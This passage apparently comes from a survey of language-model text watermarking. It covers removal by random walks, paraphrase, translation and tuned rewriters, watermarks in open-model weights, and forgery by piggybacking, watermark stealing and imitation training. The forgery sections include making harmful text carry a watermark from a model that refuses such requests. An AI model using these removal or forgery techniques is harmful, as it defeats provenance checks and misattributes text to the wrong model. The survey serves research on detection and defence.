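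An attacker facing a token-level scheme can stop the walk early. But the theorem is supposed to cover every watermark, including one in a story's plot or the order of an argument. To remove that kind, the walk would have to change the plot or the argument too.

Small edits might never remove the watermark. Suppose it depends on the heroine's name. A walk that replaces one phrase at a time has to pass through versions in which she has two names, and a good judge would reject them. The acceptable versions are then split into separate groups, and the walk stays in the group where it started.

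Zhang and colleagues answer that the attack should be possible wherever a watermark is, because both need many good responses. They are right that both need this, but the attack also needs small steps connecting those responses, which a watermark does not require.

They also allow perturbations of any size, and rewriting a whole chapter at once would rename the heroine consistently. However, a tool that can rewrite a chapter without lowering its quality is nearly good enough to write the chapter, so anyone who has one hardly needs the watermarked text.

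### Is judging easier than writing?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model good enough to write a response should also be able to judge one, and that a much weaker model can do the rewriting. To check the second point, they had the phrase-replacing model write 40 articles by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the version by Llama, the watermarked model, every time. The rewriting model was therefore much weaker than Llama, and the attack relied on the quality check to preserve the text's quality.

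The check relied partly on GPT-3.5, though, which was more capable than Llama-2-7B. An attacker with access to GPT-3.5 could have asked it to write the article instead. The experiment therefore does not show that an attacker with only weaker models can remove a stronger model's watermark.

The judges also let mistakes through. In the original football article, the player travelled by bus from the middle of Iowa. In the rewrite, he drove from Iowa City "straight down the I-35 corridor to Indianapolis", on a highway that passes through neither city, and GPT-4 rated the two versions equal. One essay was supposed to address whether beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions. After the attack, it discussed the claim that "the beginner is king" instead, which the teacher who set the question would surely notice. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4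 tended to favour whichever version they read first, and that this was a substantial problem for responses longer than 200 tokens.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality oracle cannot exist for computer code. Such an oracle would have to determine, for every program, whether it does what its prompt asks, but no algorithm can determine even whether every program will eventually stop (the halting problem). This weakens the theorem as a statement about all code, but it does little to protect the watermark in a particular program, because an attacker can test that program or make changes that cannot affect what it does, such as renaming its variables. The paper's main result is that obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing its behaviour, breaks the code watermarks studied.

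### A watermark in the model's weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls how it draws tokens and can switch off a watermark in the sampler, so the provider has to put the watermark in the weights, the numbers that make up the neural network. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues designed such a watermark and proved that an attacker with limited knowledge cannot remove it without ruining the model.

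In some language models, the last layer has a bias for each token, which raises or lowers that token's logit in every context. The provider adds a small random amount to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and keeps the list of amounts as the key. As with Unigram, the model then uses some tokens slightly more often and others slightly less, but here the size of the change to the logit varies from token to token. The detector adds up the amounts for each distinct token in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough for reliable detection.

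The proof is geometric. A model with n tokens has n biases, which together define a point in n-dimensional space. The watermark moves this point by about ε√n in a secret direction. An attacker who knew the direction could remove the watermark by moving the point back the same distance. Otherwise they have to guess, and a random step in n dimensions usually goes only about 1/√n of its length in any particular direction. Cancelling the watermark then takes a step about √n times as long as the watermark's.

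The exact theorem is slightly weaker and puts the required distance at around εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is almost 60 times the length of the watermark, ignoring constants. Christ and colleagues measure quality by how close the biases are to the originals, so a model that has moved this far counts as bad.

In tests on two older open models from Meta, the most effective attack made random changes to the model. Detection fell to 50% only when the text's quality, as scored by another language model, had dropped to 0 out of 100.

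### How both theorems can be true

The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess for the original biases is the watermarked biases, and that the attacker is equally uncertain in every direction. Christ and colleagues cite the random-walk theorem as a reason to limit what the attacker knows.

A quality oracle would supply the missing knowledge. If it reported the exact distance between any set of biases and the original, an attacker could query 50,001 well-chosen points and solve for the original biases, much as a GPS receiver finds its position from its distances to several satellites. The attacker could then subtract the original biases from the watermarked ones to get the key. The two theorems do not contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can recognise quality, while Christ and colleagues assume that the attacker largely cannot.

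The theorems also differ in whether they concern removing the watermark from a model's weights or from its responses. Both could hold for the same model. Users who couldn't remove the watermark from the weights could still edit it out of one response at a time, while the model kept producing watermarked text.

Real attackers often know more than the unremovability proof assumes. *OpenMarkX* (2025) notes that many open models have no biases in their last layer, so any that a provider adds are easy to find and delete. An attacker on such a model knows that every original bias was zero. For detection from text, the proof also covers only attackers who change these biases. Christ and colleagues leave other changes to the weights for future work.

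The most common such change is fine-tuning, or training the model further on new text. Good new text itself provides information about the original model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested Christ and colleagues' scheme alongside others and concluded that durable watermarking for open models was still an unsolved problem. Fine-tuning on general web pages damaged the watermarks more than fine-tuning on mathematics problems did.

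*OpenStamp* (2026) compared several schemes, including its own, on Llama-2-7B. Training on web text weakened all of them, and it weakened Christ and colleagues' scheme more than OpenStamp. After training on instructions, Christ and colleagues' scheme held up best, although every scheme lost some detection. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) then tested OpenStamp against changes that users make for ordinary reasons. Storing the weights less precisely or removing 30% of them left its detection rate between 86% and 95%. After 500 steps of a light form of fine-tuning, the rate fell to 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on another. People often fine-tune open models, so a provider should expect many copies of its model to lose the watermark by accident.

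### What better open models change

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues predicted that progress in AI would help the attacker more than the defender. In their thought experiment, a prompt has N good responses, and the user adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one of them meets. A model that complied would have no other good responses to choose from, so it could not embed a watermark. The thought experiment goes too far as a forecast, because no model could feasibly find the response that meets a well-designed condition. At one bit of entropy per token, a 200-token answer has about 2²⁰⁰ good versions.

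Their prediction is more convincing for the two oracles. Open models have improved greatly since Llama-2-7B, so an attacker can now run a much better judge at home. The attacker can also run a rewriting tool that handles whole paragraphs, which should make the random walk mix faster. But these models also make the walk less necessary, because for everyday tasks people can ask an unwatermarked open model for the text.

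The theorem still matters for work that only the strongest watermarked models can do well. For such work, the attacker's judge has to recognise quality that it could not produce itself. This is easy for a program that comes with a full set of tests, or a proof that software can check. But a weaker judge may not notice when a change to a subtle legal argument removes what made it better, so the walk will tend to lose qualities that the judge cannot detect.

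Better open models also undermine the assumption behind the unremovability theorem, because attackers can use each new unwatermarked model as another example of what good text looks like. An attacker could estimate the key, as with Unigram's single green list, by comparing how often the watermarked model and a similar unwatermarked one use each word.

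## What happens to watermarks when people and models rewrite the text?

Rewording the text may be enough to remove a watermark, and an attacker rarely needs to estimate a key or run a random walk. People often reword chatbot answers for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Researchers began measuring the effect of rewording within months of the first green-list paper, and their early results looked contradictory.

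### The experiments of 2023

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a model trained to paraphrase whole paragraphs. It can merge, split and reorder sentences as well as replace words. Krishna and colleagues had GPT-2 write passages of about 300 tokens with a green-list watermark, and set the false-positive rate at 1%. The watermark detector flagged every passage before paraphrasing and 57% after the most thorough rewriting. The detection rate of DetectGPT, which needs no watermark, fell from 70% to 5%. The great majority of the rewrites kept the original meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity. Krishna and colleagues recommended that providers instead store their outputs and search them for matches.

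Sadasivan and colleagues ran a paraphraser on its own output, up to five times in a row. Again with passages of about 300 tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, detection of a green-list watermark fell from 99% to about 10%. Human raters thought most of the final versions preserved the content. Small errors can add up, however, because each round starts from the last version and has no built-in check against the original. The random walk makes that comparison for every new version.

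The watermark's signal also shrinks with each round of rewriting. If each round left 60% of the remaining signal, five rounds would leave about 8% of the original, and a text would have to be about 165 times as long to provide as much evidence as before.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied with a study of paraphrasing by people as well as models. They asked 14 experienced writers to defeat the detector while roughly keeping each passage's length and meaning, and offered prizes to the most successful. The detector still found the watermark in the writers' paraphrases after 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. They explain that paraphrasers leave fragments of the original in place, and each fragment adds a little evidence until there is enough to detect the watermark.

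### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies used different detection thresholds. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a score about 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 4.3. Since the score grows with the square root of the text's length, the stricter threshold takes about 3.4 times as much text. By this arithmetic, the human paraphrases that took 800 tokens to detect at the stricter threshold would have reached the 1% threshold after about 240. Krishna and colleagues' detector missed 43% of its 300-token passages at the 1% threshold. The two results are compatible, though the match is partly luck because the watermark settings and the rewriters differed. Krishna and colleagues stressed the passages that escaped detection, while the human-paraphrase study stressed that longer texts would be caught.

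The choice of summary statistic also affects how robust a watermark appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported that AUROC stayed above 0.85 for 200-token passages paraphrased by GPT-3.5 and purpose-built models. But if the scores for paraphrased watermarked text and unwatermarked text follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 puts the two curves only about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would then flag about 20% of the paraphrased passages, and one with a 0.1% rate would flag about 5%.

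Much of the remaining variation in how well watermarks survive comes from the strength of the rewriter. Five rounds of paraphrasing remove more of the watermark than one round does, and a general chatbot can remove more than DIPPER. The green-list watermark in Ai and He's tests survived DIPPER far more often than SynthID-Text survived GPT-3.5 in Li, Qu and colleagues' tests, although the schemes and texts were different.

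### Light editing

OpenAI published test results for textGrain when it announced the watermark in October 2026. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, gives the main figures, all at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rates of about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 came from unedited answers to psychology questions in ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Such questions leave a model plenty of choice. A separate test measured the effect of editing on 400-token passages:

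| Words replaced with synonyms | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| Up to 25% | 17% |

OpenAI itself cautioned that good performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use", as Rijo reports.

We can estimate the strength of the signal from the detection rates. If the scores of watermarked passages vary by about one standard deviation, rates of 92%, 66% and 17% correspond to average scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. Changing a tenth of the words therefore removed about a quarter of the signal, and changing a quarter of them removed more than 60%. The dilution law predicts losses of 27% and 58% for a watermark that uses a window of two preceding tokens. Xiang Li, a co-author of the textGrain report, gave Desmarais the same explanation in words.

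The estimate is rough, because the model had more choice of words in some passages than in others, but it suggests that the most heavily edited passages still carried a watermark. A text edited to the same degree would have to be about seven times as long, or 3,000 tokens, to restore a 92% detection rate, and few chatbot answers are that long.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* models editing as a process that leaves each position's signal intact with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with noise. Let n be the number of tokens and Δ the probability that the model writes anything other than its most likely token. With a fixed number of columns in textGrain's table and a generous entropy budget, the paper proves that reliable detection is possible if and only if n·ε²·Δ² grows without limit as the text gets longer. So if edits leave any constant share of the signal, the watermark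 can be detected in a long enough text, though halving that share quadruples the length needed.

The corresponding quantity for Gumbel-max is roughly n·ε²·Δ. Editing therefore affects the two schemes similarly when the model has several plausible next tokens, but it weakens textGrain more when the text was nearly forced. For example, ignoring constants, in a text of 10,000 tokens with Δ at 1%, the best possible detector could find a Gumbel-max watermark if a tenth of the positions survived, but would need all of them to find a textGrain watermark.

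No other detector could extend the range of edits that textGrain survives in this setting, because the simple sum of scores already reaches the limit. A better detector could still work with less text. For any fixed share of surviving positions, the paper proves that the sum's miss rate falls more slowly with text length than the best possible rate, and it constructs a test that achieves that rate.

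The theorem assumes that the surviving positions are random, which fits scattered synonym swaps reasonably well. Rewriting only the introduction does less damage than making the same number of changes throughout the text. Subject matter also affects how much signal there is to lose. *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues) compared eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that they struggled to perform consistently across the levels. A mathematical explanation therefore has a lower detection rate even before anyone edits it.

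Sander and colleagues at Meta ran a similar test with random substitutions instead of synonyms. They used 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each from a mid-sized open model and set a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. The textGrain row shows results for their own version of OpenAI's scheme, and the last column shows results after a single paraphrase by a small open model.

| Scheme | Unedited | 10% substituted | 20% substituted | Paraphrased |
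|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |
| TextSeal2, stronger setting | 94% | 71% | 31% | 7% |

The stronger setting gives the key more influence over each word, which makes the watermark somewhat more robust but reduces the variety between answers. The gain in robustness is small compared with the loss from editing. Random substitutions would make a text unpleasant to read. Well-chosen synonyms would have much the same effect on a detector that uses only tokens, but readers would hardly mind them.

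Both sets of results come from companies testing watermarks they had designed or reimplemented. OpenAI had also given outside researchers access, but two of them, John Thickstun at Cornell and Dominik Macko at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava, had not begun an evaluation when Desmarais spoke to them. Macko's team planned to test textGrain's robustness across subjects, languages and lengths.

### Pasting and measuring edits

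People also copy part of an answer into a longer document, which leaves the watermark intact but adds unwatermarked text around it. Suppose 200 watermarked tokens would score five standard deviations on their own. In a 1,000-token essay with 800 human-written tokens, the score drops to 5/√5, or about 2.2, which is just too low for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate to flag.

TextSeal2 can instead search for marked passages within a document. If the shortest stretch is 50 tokens, it would test about 80 overlapping stretches of that essay. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% requires raising the threshold for each stretch to about 3.7 standard deviations. The copied passage, with a score of 5, exceeds that threshold if one of the stretches roughly matches its position. It may not if the student has also replaced a tenth of its words, because under the dilution law its score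 falls to about 3.3 with a three-token window.

Sander and colleagues found a way to estimate, without seeing the original, how much someone has edited a text. They merge keys that use windows of different lengths, from two preceding tokens to ten. Editing destroys the signal of the long-window keys first, so comparing the signals gives the share of changed tokens. When they replaced 12% of the tokens in 1,000 answers, the pooled estimate was 11.7%, but the median estimate for individual answers was only 5.9%. The method therefore works better on a large collection of documents than on one student's essay.

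The long windows help a provider measure edits, but they make the watermark harder to detect after editing. At the same 12% substitution rate, detection was 33%, compared with 58% when both keys used three-token windows.

### One pass through another model

In Meta's tests, one paraphrase by a model with three billion parameters left between 3% and 7% of the watermarks detectable. This is close to the 5% that an AUROC of 0.85 implies at the same false-positive rate, so the new result is consistent with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' more favorable one. Rewriting has become easier since 2023, when Krishna and colleagues had to train a special model with 11 billion parameters. A small general-purpose model is now enough.

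A 5% detection rate after paraphrasing could arise in two ways. Every paraphrase may have kept about a third of the watermark signal, with a few scoring high by chance. In that case, texts nine or ten times as long would restore the original detection rate. Or the paraphraser may have left one answer in twenty almost unchanged and completely rewritten the rest, in which case longer texts would help very little. A single detection rate can't distinguish these cases, but tests at several text lengths or the distribution of scores could.

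The baseball report that GPT-3.5 rewrote suggests that some paraphrases fall near the second case. The theorem about textGrain still applies in principle, since about 7% of the signal survived, but at that rate a 200-token answer would have to grow to 45,000 tokens. The theorems about adversarial edits don't apply, because the rewrite changed far more words than they allow.

Sentence-level watermarks such as SAMark survive paraphrasing far more often but take much more computing. No company that now watermarks its chatbot has announced one.

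Sander and colleagues list no quality scores beside the paraphrasing results, an omission that matters most for text from the strongest models. A small model can reword a friendly explanation of why the sky is blue without doing much harm, but it may well lose the nuance of a careful legal argument. Rewriting with a stronger model avoids that loss, but that model may add its own watermark (open models usually don't). If a person has ChatGPT reword an answer from Claude in a country where OpenAI marks its output, Anthropic's detector will probably find nothing and OpenAI's may find a fresh watermark. In that case, the text would still be identifiable as machine-written, but its ideas would be attributed to the wrong model.

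### Translation

Translation replaces nearly every token except names and numbers, so almost no window of the original tokens survives. It therefore falls outside every theorem that assumes a limited number of edits. Longer text doesn't help, because the additional tokens carry no signal either. For token-level schemes, translation is the clearest case of a change that preserves the meaning but removes the watermark.

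In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested three watermarking schemes on two models. Translating a model's answers into another language lowered the detection AUROC to about chance, with no loss in the quality of the answers. As a defence, they grouped each word with its translations and gave the whole group the same colour, so that the French translation of a green English word is also green. This recovered part of the lost signal, but it requires reliable dictionaries and works only to the extent that the text is translated word by word.

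According to *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, OpenAI accepts that translation or substantial rewording removes textGrain's watermark. The article also gives detection rates of only 42% to 69% for unedited text in European languages other than English. The watermark was introduced for the European Union, yet it works worse in most EU languages than in English.

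A semantic watermark could in principle survive translation, since its detector compares meanings, but its encoder would have to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. Encoders trained on many languages do this to some extent. The robustness theorem for PMark assumes that a rewrite moves the embedding very little, and this would have to be measured for a translation from English to Finnish.

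### Rewriters tuned to a watermark

The editors and models described so far mostly changed text without regard to how the watermark works. An editor who knows how it works can weaken it just as much with fewer changes. Suppose a 400-token text contains 260 green tokens under a fixed list that covers half the vocabulary, which gives a score of six. Someone who replaces tokens at random needs about 133 replacements to lower the score to four, because many of them turn a red token green or leave the colour unchanged. Someone who knows the list needs only 20, since every replacement can turn a green token red.

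A proof about arbitrary edits has to allow for the second editor. This is why proven tolerances look so small beside experimental ones.

Attackers can gain an advantage without the key. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) trained paraphrasing models to evade a particular watermark while preserving the text's quality. They assumed the attacker knows the watermarking method but not the provider's secret key. The paraphrasers required modest computing power and evaded every scheme in the study, including schemes they had not been trained against.

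That last finding suggests that the models had mostly learned to reword thoroughly without spoiling the text, a skill that works against any token-level watermark. If so, the theorems don't cover this attack for the same reason they don't cover an ordinary paraphrase, which is that it changes more words than they allow. Robustness tests that use an off-the-shelf paraphraser therefore overestimate how well a watermark would hold up against someone who had trained a model to evade it. An attacker with access to the detector could do better still by checking each rewrite before using it.

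## How can a watermark be forged?

Someone who knows which words a key favours can add a watermark or remove one. The bound on false positives covers only text written without regard to the key, so it does not rule out forgery. Suppose a forger has learned enough about a green list to choose green words 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 400-token text would then have about 240 green tokens, 40 more than expected by chance, which is a score of four standard deviations. Only 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts score that high, but about half of the forger's would. If the threshold allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, the forger would need about 136 tokens for the same success rate, so the much stricter threshold only triples the length of text required.

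Researchers have tried three routes that need neither the key nor the detector:

| Route | What the forger needs | What the forger can write |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | One genuine response | A slightly altered version of that response |
| Pattern learning | Thousands of genuine responses, the design of the scheme and an open model | Anything |
| Imitation | A collection of genuine responses and an open model to train on them | Anything |

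*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) also describes step-by-step forgery, which relies on feedback during writing, sometimes from the detector itself.

### Altering genuine output

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced piggybacking, in which an attacker changes a few words of a genuine watermarked response and blames the provider for the result. In one example, a watermarked Llama model correctly wrote that Usain Bolt had won eight Olympic gold medals. Changing "eight" to "three" lowered the passage's watermark score from 6.15 to 5.58, still well above the detection threshold of four.

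GPT-4 made similar small changes to many responses with a green-list watermark, and the detector still flagged 94% of the altered texts. In a manual check of 100 of these, 92 were fluent but now false or opposite in meaning to the original.

An attacker can forge a watermarked text by inserting a single word. Suppose a 200-token answer includes the sentence "The trial showed that the drug was safe for children", and 142 of its tokens are green, for a score of 5.9. Someone inserts "not" before "safe", which reverses the model's claim. With a one-token window, the insertion affects only whether "not" and "safe" count as green. Even if both are red, 141 of 201 tokens are green and the score is 5.7. With a four-token window, the four tokens after "not" can also turn red, but the score is still at least 5.3, so the detector flags the altered text as watermarked.

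Better robustness makes this worse. A theorem that guarantees detection after any ten edits also guarantees it after this one, and leaves the forger nine more. Pang and colleagues calculate how much unrelated text someone can add under Unigram's single green list. If the original has l tokens and scores z, and the threshold is T, the expected score stays at or above the threshold as long as the number of added tokens is at most

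l × (z² − T²) / T².

An attacker can add 250 unwatermarked tokens to a 200-token text with a score of 6 before its average score falls to a threshold of 4. If the watermark is stronger and the text scores 8, the limit is 600 tokens. Only about half of the texts at the limit would pass, because their average score equals the threshold. The limit was lower in practice when Pang and colleagues inserted offensive words at random positions. Under each of three schemes, the median text could take additions of a little over 20% of its length and still be detected as watermarked.

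The detector cannot distinguish this forger from an honest editor, because someone who inserts "not" to correct the chatbot's error about the trial's result produces exactly the same text. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* similarly points out that the boundary between spoofed and edited text is unclear, and that mixing human and machine writing is a normal use of these models. The detector's result for the altered answer is in a sense correct, since the model wrote nearly all of it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model made the claim. The definition of unforgeability does not count such a text as a forgery, because it is close to something the model wrote.

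Even a watermark attached to the meaning of the text can survive a small edit that changes "safe" to "not safe". The encoders that these schemes rely on often miss large changes of meaning caused by small edits, as *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) notes. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains the encoder to respond to edits that change the meaning and to ignore other edits. If someone turns a watermarked tribute into harsh criticism, the detector should then no longer find the watermark. This protects the provider's reputation, but the detector also stops reporting that a model wrote most of the text.

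### Learning which words the key favours

Piggybacking limits the forger to small changes. To write freely, a forger has to learn part of the watermark's pattern. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev did this for several green-list schemes in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model and compared how often each word followed a given context in those responses and in an ordinary model's output. A word that was much more common in the watermarked responses was probably green in that context. They then biased an open model towards such words. The 30,000 responses would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and about 10,000 gave nearly the same results.

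They set the detector's false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000 and counted a forgery as successful only if GPT-4 also rated the text at least 6.5 out of 10. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. The ranges below cover two watermarked models and two sets of prompts, one of them made up of harmful requests:

| Scheme | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Unigram (no window) | 79–85% |
| Green list, one-token window | 82–96% |
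| SelfHash, a green list with a longer window | 81–87% |
| Green list, sum of three preceding tokens | 54–77% |

The harmful requests did not lower the success rate. One of the watermarked models refused every such request, but the open model that the forgers used refused only 4%. A forger can therefore learn a watermark from harmless answers and put it on text that the provider's model would refuse to write. The forgers could also add the watermark while paraphrasing an existing text, and this succeeded at least 74% of the time.

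Success rates depend on whether a study requires the forgeries to be readable. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a later attack, DE-MARK, on a green-list scheme, using a detector calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries, but only 47% to 64% also passed an automatic check of text quality. DE-MARK also needs more access, since the attacker in this version can see the watermarked model's probabilities for possible next tokens.

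### Short and long windows

A longer window makes the pattern harder to learn because there are more green lists to work out. Jovanović and colleagues' 30,000 responses contained at most 24 million tokens. Llama 2, the model they attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a one-token window gives 32,000 green lists, each with up to 750 examples on average. A three-token window gives about 33 trillion lists, and almost none of them appear in the sample. The forger can then learn the lists only for three-token sequences that occur often.

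A longer window makes a watermark harder to forge because it gives a forger fewer examples of each list. But under the dilution law, the same edits also erase more of the signal, which makes the watermark easier to remove.

SelfHash, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended, was an attempt to get both advantages. A fixed numerical rule selects one token from a group of four, made up of the next token and the three before it. Whether the next token is green depends only on the selected token and the next token itself, so editing any of the others often makes no difference. On answers of about 1,000 tokens, the paraphraser DIPPER removed this watermark at most 3% of the time, compared with 71% to 92% for the scheme that sums three tokens.

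The same shortcut helps the forger, who can pool all the examples that share the decisive token. When Jovanović and colleagues left out the pooling, their success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%. The learned pattern also helped with removal. When they used it to steer DIPPER away from words that were probably green, DIPPER removed the SelfHash watermark from 76–90% of the long answers.

Jovanović and colleagues conclude that resistance to forgery and resistance to removal do not conflict, because an attacker can use one stolen pattern to defeat both. That is true of the short-window schemes once an attacker has learned the pattern. But the scheme that sums three tokens was harder to forge than the others and much easier to remove by ordinary paraphrasing, as a tradeoff between the two kinds of resistance would predict.

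A provider can also use several keys, as Mistral does. Pang and colleagues reproduced the pattern-learning attack with about 2.2 million tokens of watermarked text. It succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three, and almost never against more than seven. But they also showed that using more keys makes the watermark easier to remove. An attacker who requests the same next token repeatedly sees choices made under different keys, and these average out to the model's ordinary distribution. This removed the watermark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven, though it takes many requests because the attacker has to build the text one token at a time. Several keys may also protect less well against forgery when the attacker collects more text. Jovanović and colleagues, who had up to ten times as much, report successful forgery even against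 a server with several keys.

### Tests of SynthID-Text

In December 2024, two months after Google published SynthID-Text, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich tried the pattern-learning attack on it in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. Two of them had helped develop the attack. They ran the watermark on their own copy of Llama 2, not on Gemini. With 30,000 responses and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 4% of their forgeries succeeded.

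They found the reason by adding SynthID-Text's features one at a time to a green-list scheme that the attack could forge 82% of the time:

| Scheme | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Green list | 82% |
| With the window lengthened to four tokens | 15% |
| With tournament sampling as well | 9% |
| With repeated windows left unmarked as well | 4% |

Most of the difference came from the window. Leaving repeated windows unmarked helps because the forger's sample then contains less watermarked text to learn from. With 90,000 responses, which would have cost about $126 at the earlier prices, success rose to 15% again. Google's trained detector brought success back down to 5%. That detector also learns how the provider's model writes, so it is partly a style classifier and has a looser false-positive guarantee.

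The forgeries also left statistical traces. In an experiment with 2,000 attempts, a separate test could reliably tell forged text from genuinely watermarked text, given enough text. This is probably because a forger knows the watermark's pattern well for words that follow common phrases but hardly at all for words that follow rare ones, while the real watermark works equally well after both.

Removing the watermark was easy compared with forging it. DIPPER removed it from more than 90% of answers averaging 1,000 tokens without knowledge of the pattern, and from nearly all of them with that knowledge. Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of this weakness to the four-token window, the feature that did most to prevent forgery. Their 4% result comes from an attack designed for green lists, so a forger with a different method might do better against SynthID-Text.

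### Training a model to imitate the watermark

A forger can also train a second model on watermarked text so that it learns the pattern, without working out any lists. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) generated 640,000 watermarked passages with Llama 2 and trained another copy of the model on them. The copy produced watermarked text with ordinary random sampling.

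Longer windows made this harder too. The table gives the median p-value of the copy's 200-token passages. A p-value here is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high as the passage, so the median would be 0.5 without any watermark.

| Tokens in the window | Green list | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000000002 | not tested |
| 1 | 0.0000008 | not tested |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.00000000000000003 |
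| 3 | not tested | 0.006 |
| 4 | not tested | 0.3 |

With a four-token window, the copy learned almost nothing. But its results kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off, so a long window mainly increases the amount of data needed for imitation.

Gu and colleagues also used the method to forge the watermark of a chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. The imitator gave harmful answers 71% of the time, and the median p-value of those answers was 0.002. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore have flagged more than half of them, but one set at 1 in 1,000 would have missed more than half. Gu and colleagues conclude that watermarks should be used to detect machine-written text but not to blame a particular model for it. Imitation doesn't undermine detection, since the forged text is machine-written too.

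In *DITTO* (October 2025), An, Park and colleagues reported stronger forgeries from only 10,000 watermarked responses. They trained an open model on the responses, measured how the training shifted the scores it gave to possible next words, and added an amplified version of that shift to the scores of the model that wrote the forgeries. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector accepted 51% to 97% of the green-list forgeries. For SynthID-Text, it accepted 80% to 87% on creative-writing tasks, so the scheme's resistance to the ETH attack did not extend to this one.

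For book reports, however, the detector accepted only 1% to 8% of the SynthID-Text forgeries, which is hardly better than the 2% to 3% it flagged of plain output from the same open models. An and colleagues' claim that the method can imitate watermarks in general is therefore too strong. Their other success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the detector flagged 1% to 10% of unwatermarked text across the tests, at least ten times the intended rate. They also judged quality by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, so dull or repetitive text scores well. Most tests used two models from the same family. When the watermarked model came from a different family, the success rate for creative writing was 35% to 42%.

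*RLSpoofer* (2026) reports strong results against six schemes after training on only 100 pairs of human texts and watermarked paraphrases. If this holds up, limiting how many responses a customer can request would do little to stop forgery. The result would be surprising for schemes with long windows, because 100 passages contain very few repetitions of any four-token sequence. An attack that needs so few examples must be learning something other than a separate list for each window.

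### Pairing two watermarks

A single watermark cannot both survive an edit and reveal it, so Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, combine a durable watermark meant to survive edits with a fragile one meant to reveal them. Both influence every token through tournament sampling, with some rounds assigned to each. The durable watermark depends on one preceding token, and the fragile one on everything written so far.

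If someone inserts "not" before "safe", the durable watermark loses one or two scores. The fragile one fails at every position from there on, because the preceding text has changed. The detector classifies a text as intact if both scores are high, as tampered with if only the durable score is high, and as unwatermarked if the durable score is low.

The tests used two small open models, 300-token texts (200 tokens when the attacker had reversed the sentiment) and a 1% rate of false alarms on intact text. The detector caught 89.5% to 100% of altered texts in most tests. No single watermark caught more than 23.1%. Adding the fragile watermark somewhat weakens the durable one, because both use the same entropy. In one test, giving the durable watermark four times as many rounds as the fragile one, instead of an equal number, raised detection after paraphrasing from 82% to 92% but lowered detection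 of reversed sentiment from 99% to 97%.

These tests changed many words, but a single change near the end is harder to catch. Suppose intact texts have an average fragile score of 9 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate at about 6.7. Inserting a "not" halfway through reduces the score to about 4.5, well below the threshold. Inserting it nine-tenths of the way through reduces the score only to about 8.1, so the detector will probably call the text intact. Feng and colleagues suggest checking the final stretch separately.

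A digital signature could also serve as the fragile part, and an earlier scheme, Bileve, embeds one in the words. When Feng and colleagues tested Bileve, the signature failed on 91% of unaltered texts. Bileve signs the model's tokens, and splitting the finished text into tokens again does not always give the same ones. Feng and colleagues' own fragile watermark depends on the visible characters instead.

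*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses two watermarks to help distinguish abuse that an outsider added from abuse that the model wrote. A neural network produces two patterns that agree when the text is harmless and diverge when it is harmful. The model uses one pattern for harmless passages and the other for harmful ones. If someone adds abuse to a harmless answer, the detector finds that the text is now harmful but mostly lacks the pattern the model would have used for harmful text.

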